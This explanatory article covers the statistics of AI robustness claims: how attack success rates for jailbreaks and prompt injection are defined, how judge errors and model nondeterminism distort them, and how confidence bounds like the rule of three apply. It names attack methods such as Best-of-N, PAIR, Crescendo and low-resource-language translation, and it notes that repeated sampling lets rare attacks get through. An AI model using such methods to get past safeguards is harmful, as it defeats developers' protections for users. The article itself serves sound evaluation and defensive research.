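# Certifying defenses when attacks and models behave randomly: the statistics of robustness claims

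## What is being claimed when a defense is said to work?

Companies that release AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and usually add other safeguards, such as a second model that screens prompts and answers. An attack is an input, or a method for producing inputs, intended to make the model do what its developer tried to prevent. A defense is any measure meant to stop attacks. Language models generally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get different answers, and an attack that failed ninety-nine times can work on the hundredth try. Claims about how well a defense works are therefore claims about probabilities, which testers have to infer from a limited number of attempts.

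The older research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, as when a doctored stop sign passes for a speed limit sign. The usual score there is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. With chatbots came the jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection has a different victim. A third party plants an instruction in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, in order to divert the model from the user's task. (Terms vary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this *indirect* prompt injection and use the plain term more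 widely.)

Suppose a company adds a safeguard to its model, and the model then refuses all 500 attack prompts that a test team sends it. Each trial consists of one attack prompt, one response and one verdict from a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the success criterion it stands in for, which is what the developer would count as harmful on careful inspection. A judge's verdicts can differ greatly from that criterion. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into little-spoken languages. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a model judged the responses using a written scoring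 guide. Many of the responses that the rule counted as successes merely translated the request back into English. So the result "refused 500 of 500" depends on what the judge counts as a refusal. Assume for the moment that the judge got all 500 right.

### Responses and goals

The attack success rate (ASR) in this test is zero under any definition. With even a few successes, the definition matters, because people use the term for two different proportions.

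Suppose the 500 prompts covered 50 goals, with ten prompts for each, and five prompts succeeded. A goal is one particular thing the attacker wants from the model. The ASR per response is then 1%. The ASR per goal is 10% if the five successes were for different goals and 2% if they were all for the same goal. Both definitions are in use. Chouldechova and colleagues, like Nguyen and colleagues, describe the ASR as a share of goals, and point out that its name leads people to misread it as a share of attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides by the number of responses. So does *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which counts an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges rule it harmful.

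The per-goal rate cannot be interpreted without knowing how many attempts each goal received, so careful authors report ASR@N, the share of goals on which at least one of N attempts succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time on a given request has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. They also tested 50 plainly worded harmful requests, with no attack, on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. In their main benchmark, the model judge counted none of these requests as successes. When they repeated each request 100 times, the per-goal rate was 50%. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so 50% may be too high, but a single refusal per request was clearly poor evidence that the model would keep refusing.

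### Three claims

"The model refused 500 of 500 prompts" describes something that happened. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it with the survival rate among patients in a clinical trial, where nobody disputes the count but people dispute extending it to patients outside the trial. "The defense works" also extends the count beyond what was observed, and it can mean any of the following.

1. This fixed attack succeeds with probability below *p*.
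2. Attacks drawn from this distribution succeed with average probability below *p*.
3. No attack open to an attacker with budget *B* succeeds with probability above *p*.

Here *p* is the number the speaker commits to, say 1%. Claims 1 and 2 use the per-attempt success probability *s*(*a*), the chance that a single trial of attack *a* on a given goal succeeds. Claim 1 is about *s*(*a*) for one attack, and claim 2 is about the average of *s*(*a*) over an attack distribution, a process fixed in advance from which the testers draw their attacks. Claim 3 is about the largest *s*(*a*) among all attacks the budget allows, whether the budget is in queries, money or hours. If the budget covers repeated tries, "attack" in claim 3 has to mean the whole campaign, and success means that at least one try succeeds.

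Which claim the 500 refusals support depends on how the team chose its prompts. If it sent one prompt 500 times, it has evidence for claim 1 and has learned almost nothing about other prompts. If it drew 500 different prompts from some generator or collection, it has evidence for claim 2 as applied to that generator or collection. The mix of prompts matters a good deal. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, three families of persuasive or adaptive attacks (attacks revised in response to the defense) accounted for 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8. A test set with fewer of these attacks would have given the same model a better score.

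"This attack is dead" is claim 1 with a small *p*. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier in Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocked one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That result is useful, but it covers only one technique and leaves room for a success rate of nearly 1%. A technique is also seldom a single prompt. If it can be worded in a thousand ways, "this technique is dead" is a narrow version of claim 2, and whoever makes the claim should say which wordings the testers tried and how they picked them.

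Headlines tend to go further beyond the evidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers a result much like the 500 refusals: attackers never succeeded in 129 test scenarios against browser agents running on Claude Opus 5. The word "solved" expresses claim 3. The same article reports a broader prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The two results are compatible because the zero applies only to the 129 scenarios and however many attempts each allowed.

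### Average case and worst case

Claim 3 implies the other two. If no attack within the budget has a success probability above *p*, then neither does any particular attack, and the average over any set of these attacks is also at most *p*. The other two claims do not imply claim 3. If 999 of 1,000 attack prompts never work and one always works, the average success probability is 0.1%, so claim 2 holds for *p* = 1%, but an attacker who knows the working prompt succeeds every time. A team that draws 500 prompts at random from this collection, with repeats allowed, has about a 61% chance of missing the working prompt and reporting 500 refusals out of 500.

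Real models can be nearly this uneven. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published jailbreak methods against ten models with the same test code and the same judge. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the methods had a mean ASR of 29.5%, but six of them scored 0% and one scored 94%. Against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the mean was only 9.13% and half the methods scored 0%, but one scored 82%. The mean is the right number for an attacker who picks a method at random, but most attackers can read the literature and will start with the method that scored highest.

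In research on adversarial examples, "worst case" can describe a measure that is partly an average. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a common definition, which takes the most damaging permitted change to each natural input and averages the damage over inputs. Robust accuracy is likewise a worst case over the attacker's changes and an average over images, so a classifier with 90% robust accuracy is still fooled by some permitted change on one image in ten. The counterpart for a chatbot would be the share of goals for which even the best attack fails. A test's per-goal ASR gives an optimistic estimate of this share, because the testers' best attack is rarely the best possible.

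This is also why sampling can support the first two claims but not claim 3. One can repeatedly sample responses to a fixed attack (claim 1) or attacks from a stated distribution (claim 2), and the observed share will approach the true rate as the sample grows. Claim 3 concerns a maximum, and the attack that determines it may be one that sampling would produce once in a billion draws, or never, even though an attacker could find it by searching directly. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests of a system that fails one time in a billion have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and no list of failed attacks can show that.

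A claim that a defense works therefore needs support beyond the trials. That support can be a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set, as certificates aim to provide. It can also be an assumption about how the rare, dangerous attacks relate to the common, harmless ones, or reports from capable people who knew how the defense worked, tried hard to break it and failed. Such reports are the most common support, and relying on them requires judging how hard those people tried. A low attack success rate on a public benchmark is a poor substitute. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defenses with near-zero rates on such benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

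Claim 3 also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, what it can change and what resources it has. Without one, no defense could meet the claim, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues add that a defense without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, and so of little use to science. If a developer claims robustness against changes up to a certain size, a successful attack with larger changes may show that the defense has little practical value, but it does not make the claim false. Carlini and colleagues also advise assuming that the attacker understands the defense completely, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract.

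### What a confidence bound guarantees

Even for claims 1 and 2, 500 refusals do not show that the success rate is zero. Evaluators usually quantify the remaining risk with an upper confidence bound, which is computed by a method that has only a small, stated chance of giving a value below the true rate. For 500 independent trials without a success, a rule of thumb called the rule of three gives a 95% bound of about 0.6%. An attack with a true success rate of 0.6% would produce 500 refusals in a row only about one time in twenty, and an attack with a higher rate would do so even less often.

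The 95% is a property of the method. A team that computes such bounds for every defense it tests will set the bound below the true rate in at most about 5% of cases. It does not follow that *this* defense has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.6%. That claim would also require an assumption, made before testing, about how well defenses of its kind tend to work. The difference is clearest when only some results are published. If 1,000 defenses each let through 1% of attacks, and each is tested in 500 trials, about seven will pass without a single failure by luck. If only those seven teams publish, each with a correctly computed bound of 0.6%, every published bound will be below the true rate of 1%.

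The bound accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the trials were independent, that the judge was right and that the model has not changed since the test. It applies only to the attack or distribution that the team sampled, so it does not cover an attacker who uses a different distribution.

### Small rates at large scale

Even a failure rate far below a bound of 0.6% can produce many failures in a heavily used service. If one response in a million were a failure, a test of 500 prompts would have about a 0.05% chance of revealing the problem. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* puts OpenAI's traffic in July 2025 at 2.5 billion prompts a day, which would mean about 2,500 failures a day at that rate.

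A success rate measured on attack prompts applies only to the attacks in the traffic, and hardly anyone outside the companies knows what share of the traffic they make up. If one prompt in ten thousand were an attack, a billion prompts a day would include 100,000 attacks. At a success rate of 0.6%, which the 500 refusals cannot rule out, 600 of them would succeed each day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the gap in scale between evaluation sets, which usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models, which handle billions daily. They give each query *i* its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing the unwanted behavior. If each query runs once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). With every *p*ᵢ at one in a million, that chance is 0.05% for 500 queries, 63% for a million and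 practically 100% for a billion. For the gravest harms, a single failure may be unacceptable. Jones and colleagues also warn that real users may send queries unlike those in the test, in which case even the estimated failure rate per query will be wrong.

Their measurements also suggest that the probabilities are far from equal, and that the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk. A thousand failures a day might come from a thousand people who each got one odd answer, or from one person who has a prompt that works every time and sent it a thousand times. The developer can block that prompt once somebody finds it, but has no single prompt to block when the failures are scattered.

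## Where does the randomness come from, and how much of it is the judge's?

A trial can end differently on a second attempt because the model draws its words partly at random, the computers that run it can round numbers differently, many attacks make random choices, and the judge may give the same response a different verdict. Real attackers also face the randomness of the model and its computers, so it belongs in the success rate. The judge's randomness is measurement error because it changes the reported rate but not what an attacker obtains. Testers can detect it by saving each response and having the judge assess it again.

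### Token sampling

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Each probability is proportional to exp(score/*T*), where the operator sets the temperature *T*. Suppose only two first tokens are plausible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer, and the refusal token scores 3 points higher. At *T* = 1 the model starts an answer in 4.7% of runs, and at *T* = 0.5 in 0.25%. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the first draw can determine whether the whole response is a refusal.

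In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four fairly small open models to measure how often the outcome changes. He ran each prompt under 20 settings, combining four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws). A judge model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings.

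Not all of these prompts switched between refusal and real help. On average across models, 24.9% of prompts got more than one label, but this drops to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The 20 settings also mix temperatures, whereas an operator normally uses one. With the temperature fixed at 1, five seeds gave more than one label for 13 to 24% of prompts. But 20 responses can miss rare changes. If a prompt gets a different label once in 100 runs, the chance of seeing that label in 20 runs is only 18%.

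The unstable prompts were mostly ones where the rules are unclear. For nearly nine in ten requests involving copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable. So the instability measured in a test depends on how many borderline requests the test contains.

Larsen also found that a single response's label matched the majority label of all 20 responses for 92.4% of prompts, and he recommends at least three responses per prompt. The majority label is a good guide to what an ordinary user will get, but it understates the risk from an attacker, who can keep resending a prompt that the model refuses 19 times out of 20. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that models with similar scores on an ordinary benchmark had markedly different failure probabilities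 when testers repeated each prompt many times.

Totals also vary from run to run, especially when they are based on few cases. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for their users, one small model obeyed injected instructions 57% of the time with one seed, and 46% and 47% with two others. A developer who changed the defense between the first two runs could easily have credited the change with an 11-point improvement.

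### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but a model using it can still give different responses to the same prompt, contrary to what many evaluators assume. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's commercial models at temperature zero. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

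The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and each number inside the model is a sum over many terms. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep all of a chip's cores busy, so each core can do a whole sum by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several of them and then combine the parts. That groups the additions differently, which changes the rounding. An identical batch would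 give an identical result, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which is random to any one user. Horace He rejects the more common explanation, that cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the computations that produce a model's output hardly ever depend on that order.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that these tiny differences matter only when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied. Such near-ties are fairly common in long responses. He asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size,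 all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, such software took 42 seconds for a job that the standard version finished in 26.

Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy outputs changed with the batch size and the type and number of chips, and that computing with 32 bits per number instead of 16 almost eliminated the differences. A second lab may therefore fail to reproduce a refusal even if it uses the same prompt, model and temperature.

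Most changes in a response's wording between runs don't change the verdict. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested models on encoded prompts and found that only 12 to 58% of greedy responses were identical from one run to the next, but the verdict changed in only 1.0 to 4.3% of cases, and these changes nearly canceled out in the totals. Larsen's figure is higher, with 5 to 12% of his prompts receiving more than one label over five runs, even at temperature zero.

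*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for changes caused by batching alone, and its results show how easily a scorer can exaggerate them. Kadadekar ran the same prompts through three small models at temperature zero with different batch sizes. The automated scoring changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts but only 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, which suggested that batching was a particular danger to safety. He then read 63 of the apparent changes himself and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. The other 46, nearly three quarters, were scorer errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as something else. Correcting for these errors lowered the safety rate to about 0.16%, though this figure is approximate because one person made all the judgments.

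In an extension to 15 models, responses to safety prompts changed about as often as responses to other prompts, and 159 changes went from compliance to refusal against 81 in the opposite direction. Neither result supports the suspicion about safety. The rate of such changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. These numbers come from automated scoring without manual correction, so they may also be too high. Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the response and found no overall effect, though the test could only have detected a difference of about 4.7 percentage points or more.

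His last experiment traces the changes to the software's sensitivity to batch size. He reran 55 cases that had changed before. With standard software 22 changed again, and with software that is insensitive to batch size none did. Because the 55 cases were selected for being unstable, 22 out of 55 doesn't measure how common such changes are. Kadadekar advises testing refusals with the batch settings and software that the deployed service uses. This is worth the effort when the claim is that an attack succeeds less than once in a thousand tries.

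### The attack's own random choices

Many attacks are themselves random. Best-of-N, which Monteuuis and colleagues tested, makes many randomly altered copies of a request and stops when one succeeds. In three others, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, a second model, which also samples its tokens, writes and revises the prompts. A team that runs such an attack twice is therefore testing two different sets of prompts.

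Monteuuis and colleagues ran each of these attacks with five seeds against open models of various sizes. In most configurations, the choice of seed changed the ASR by no more than 20 percentage points, but in one version of Best-of-N it changed it by 50. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds. The target model's temperature mattered somewhat less, changing the ASR by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction.

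A single failed run of a randomized attack is evidence only about the prompts that run produced. To say that the *method* fails, a team has to rerun it from the start several times. Attacks also often use a judge to decide when to stop, so the judge's mistakes can affect which prompts the attacks keep, including prompts that worked once by luck.

### A judge that changes its mind

Judge models also have a temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, for up to ten verdicts each time and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". Going from one verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 configurations. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. When the judge's temperature was zero, asking ten times made no difference, so the whole decline came from the judge. Under the ten-verdict rule, Crescendo's ASR was 86%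 at a judge temperature of zero and 32% at a temperature of 1.

The decline alone does not justify their conclusion that a single verdict inflates the ASR. If a judge calls a response harmful nine times out of ten, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time, whether or not the response really is harmful. Requiring unanimity therefore removes both false alarms and real successes, and human labels are needed to determine how many of each.

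The sizes of these effects are also uncertain, because the test set was apparently small. The paper's main text mentions ten prompts, but its appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000. The reported rates are nearly all multiples of two percentage points, which fits ten prompts with five seeds. With 50 results, a rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67 to 89%, even if all 50 are independent. The results are still convincing evidence that the ASR fell in every configuration.

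Setting a judge's temperature to zero does not guarantee stable verdicts, because judges run on the same kind of hardware as other models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts varied between runs even with the judge's version fixed and its temperature at zero. It recommends running a judge at least five times and reporting the share of items on which the verdict changed.

In Larsen's data, when Llama 3.1 gave character-for-character identical responses, the judge's label changed for only 0.2% of prompts. Judges can also be inconsistent by giving different labels to two responses that mean the same thing. Larsen had a second judge model label the responses and kept only those on which both judges agreed. The share of prompts with more than one label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He takes the difference, about a third of the instability, as the most that judge noise could explain,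 but the true share could be higher because this filter does not remove mistakes that both judges make.

### False alarms

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Two numbers describe its errors. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of real failures that it recognizes. If *p* is the true success rate, the rate *q* that the judge reports is

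*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*).

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the failures that it mistakes for successes. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. Testers estimate Se and Sp from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labeled.

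When successes are rare, a judge with even slightly imperfect specificity can greatly inflate the reported success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds in 100 of 100,000 trials, or 0.1%. A judge with perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity flags all 100 successes, but also 1% of the 99,900 failures, or 999. False alarms then outnumber real successes by about ten to one, and the reported rate is 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

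The formula recovers the true 0.1% only if the team knows the specificity almost exactly. If the team believes it is 99.1%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%, and if the team believes it is 98.9%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 failed trials, and do so more reliably than human labelers usually do. Having people read the 1,099 flagged responses and discard the false alarms takes far less work and requires no estimate of specificity.

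Precision, the share of a judge's flags that are right, depends on the attack's success rate as well as on the judge. If half of all trials succeeded, 99% of the same judge's flags would be right, compared with 9% in the example above. A judge that did well when people checked it against a weak defense can therefore be nearly useless for a strong one.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) studied how precise judges are in practice in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five common attacks on four open models and used an automated judge, StrongREJECT, to screen the responses. People then labeled 6,642 of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437 (22%) were (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

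"Coin flip" fairly describes how these judges did on hard cases. One judge had already flagged every response in the sample as a successful attack, rightly or wrongly, so the sample excluded the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and are easy to recognize. The judges' accuracy over a whole test would be much higher. But an ASR counts only flagged responses, so the hard cases are the ones that matter for it.

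Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then 500 harmless responses have a 99% chance of producing at least one false success. The Best-of-N attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison highlighted by Schwinn and colleagues, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before they corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

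Their results also cast doubt on the correction formula's assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same when the model or the attack changes. One widely used judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1's responses to plain harmful requests, but 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The formula also works poorly for judges this weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small. If that number is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in *q* becomes an error of ten points in *p*.

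### Missed successes

A clean result has the opposite problem. If the judge flagged nothing in 500 trials, there were no false alarms to remove, but it may have missed successes. The chance that it flags any given trial is at least Se × *p*. With no flags in *n* independent trials, the rule of three therefore says that Se × *p* is at most about 3/*n*, and so

*p* is at most about 3/(*n* × Se).

For 500 trials and a perfect judge, the bound is 0.6%. It rises to 1.2% if the judge catches half of all successes and to 3% if it catches a fifth. The last case is plausible, since *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. The correction formula doesn't help here, because with *q* = 0 it gives zero or a negative number, however many successes the judge missed. If nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity,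 there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* makes the same point about any judge that reports a rate of 0% without human data to support it.

Measuring the judge's sensitivity requires real successes, which are rare against a strong defense. Testers can use successful attacks on weaker models and count how many the judge catches. If it catches all of 30, the rule of three again implies that it might still miss up to about 10% of successes. Its sensitivity is then at least about 90%, and the bound for 500 clean trials rises from 0.6% to 0.67%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has 90% confidence rather than 95%.

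A judge's average sensitivity can also hide a kind of harmful answer that it always misses. If a judge detects ordinary harmful answers but never coded ones, then 500 trials in which it finds no harm give no evidence about whether an attack that produces coded answers works. People need to read some of the responses that the judge passed for each kind of attack.

For pass-or-fail decisions, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. The test compares the raw failure rate measured by the judge with a threshold that allows for the judge's errors, to limit the risk of certifying a model that should have failed.

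### Repeated verdicts and panels

A second judge can catch the first judge's false alarms, but how many it catches depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In the example with 100,000 trials, a second judge with the same 1% false-alarm rate would confirm only about ten of the 999 false alarms if its errors were independent of the first judge's, but all 999 if both judges made the same mistakes.

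Asking the same judge again largely repeats its errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) had seven open models decide whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, collecting ten verdicts per item at a temperature of 0.7. They then computed the effective sample size, which discounts verdicts that tend to agree. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under their statistical model, even an unlimited number would be worth less than two. A majority vote removes a judge's random variation, but if the judge misreads a response the same way nearly every time, the majority will be wrong too. In simulations with independent errors, a majority of ten verdicts classified 99.6% of items correctly, compared with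 86% for a single verdict. When errors were strongly correlated, the vote had no advantage over a single verdict.

Different models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators determined the right answer. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Human annotators shared errors too,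 but less, and by a rough estimate ten of them were worth four to six independent ones.

Neither of these studies involved jailbreaks, but evidence from Schwinn and colleagues suggests that judges of harmful content also share many of their errors. For several kinds of harmful request, their four safety judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong according to the human labels. When three of them misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too.

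Human labels are a better use of the money. For the weakest judges Zhang and Martinez studied, labels on five to seven items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 percentage points to 3. But they chose those items to contain the right proportion of correct answers, which a random sample would not guarantee. Correct answers were also common in their data. If only one trial in a thousand succeeds, seven random responses will almost certainly include no success. In that case, the labelers have to read everything the judge flagged and a large sample of what it passed.

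## How many failed attacks does it take to say that an attack is dead?

The answer depends on how small the per-attempt success probability *p* must be for the attack to count as dead. To say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, a team needs 299 trials without a success. For 0.1% it needs 2,995, and for 0.01% nearly 30,000. These numbers hold if the judge makes no mistakes, the number of trials is fixed in advance, and the trials are independent (similar trials provide less information).

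### No successes

If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, a single trial fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the run would have a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 trials this gives 0.99%. Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

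Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in a medical journal in 1983, under the title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to reports on keyhole surgery. None of the reports mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The largest report was still compatible with such injuries in up to 0.4% of operations, and the smallest with up to 12%. The rule is a good approximation even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact formula gives 14%.

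### One success or more

The same reasoning works when some attacks have succeeded. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the upper bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer successes would have a 5% chance. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves and no approximation to them. For one success the equation is

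(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

and its solution is about 4.7/*n*. For two successes the bound is about 6.3/*n*.

| Successes | One-sided 95% upper bound | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 1 of 300 | 1.6% | 1.8% |

A two-sided interval splits the 5% risk of error between its lower and upper ends. Its upper end is the attack success rate at which the observed result would have a 2.5% chance, which is about 3.7/*n* for zero successes. The one-sided bound suits a claim that an attack is dead, because the claim still holds if the true rate is lower than the bound. But two teams with identical data can report 1.0% and 1.2% if they use different kinds of bound, so a report should say which kind it gives.

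Developers rarely disclose both numbers that the calculation needs, the count of successful attacks and the count of trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) found both in only one of nine documents from leading AI developers. That document, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, reported that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact two-sided interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response remains unknown because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt.

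### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars use a normal approximation, *r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed attack success rate and *n* is the number of trials. If no attack succeeded, *r* is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, however many trials the team ran. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gives the same interval, because resampling a list of zeros yields only zeros.

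Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) They drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100% and simulated tests with 3 to 100 trials for each. With 100 trials, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

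That shortfall is an average over all success rates, and the approximation is worst near zero. If an attack works 1% of the time, 37% of 100-trial tests will have no successes. The interval from each of those tests has zero width and misses the true rate, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's 1927 interval, because the Clopper-Pearson interval tends to be wider than necessary. That is good advice for a benchmark score, but the exact Clopper-Pearson bound seems better for a claim that an attack is dead. Wilson's one-sided 95% bound for 0 successes in 300 attempts is 0.89%, but an attack with that success rate would still fail 300 times in a row 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

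### What the tester believed beforehand

To calculate the probability that an attack's success rate is low, a tester needs Bayes' rule and a *prior*, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before the test. A confidence bound does not give this probability. The convenient prior is a beta distribution, whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, act roughly like *a* successes and *b* failures already seen. After *n* failures and no successes in the test, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is also a beta distribution, with parameters *a* and *b* + *n*.

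With a uniform prior, where *a* and *b* are both 1 and every rate is equally plausible, the 95% bound is about 3/(*n* + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when no successes have been observed. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray images that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The uniform prior gives a bound of 1.8%. Another standard "noninformative" prior, with *a* and *b* both 0.5, gives about 1.1%, and as *a* and *b* shrink further the bound approaches zero. Statisticians have defended all of these priors as ways of expressing ignorance. They would give nearly the same answer if the data contained plenty of successes and failures, but with no successes the data add nothing to *a*.

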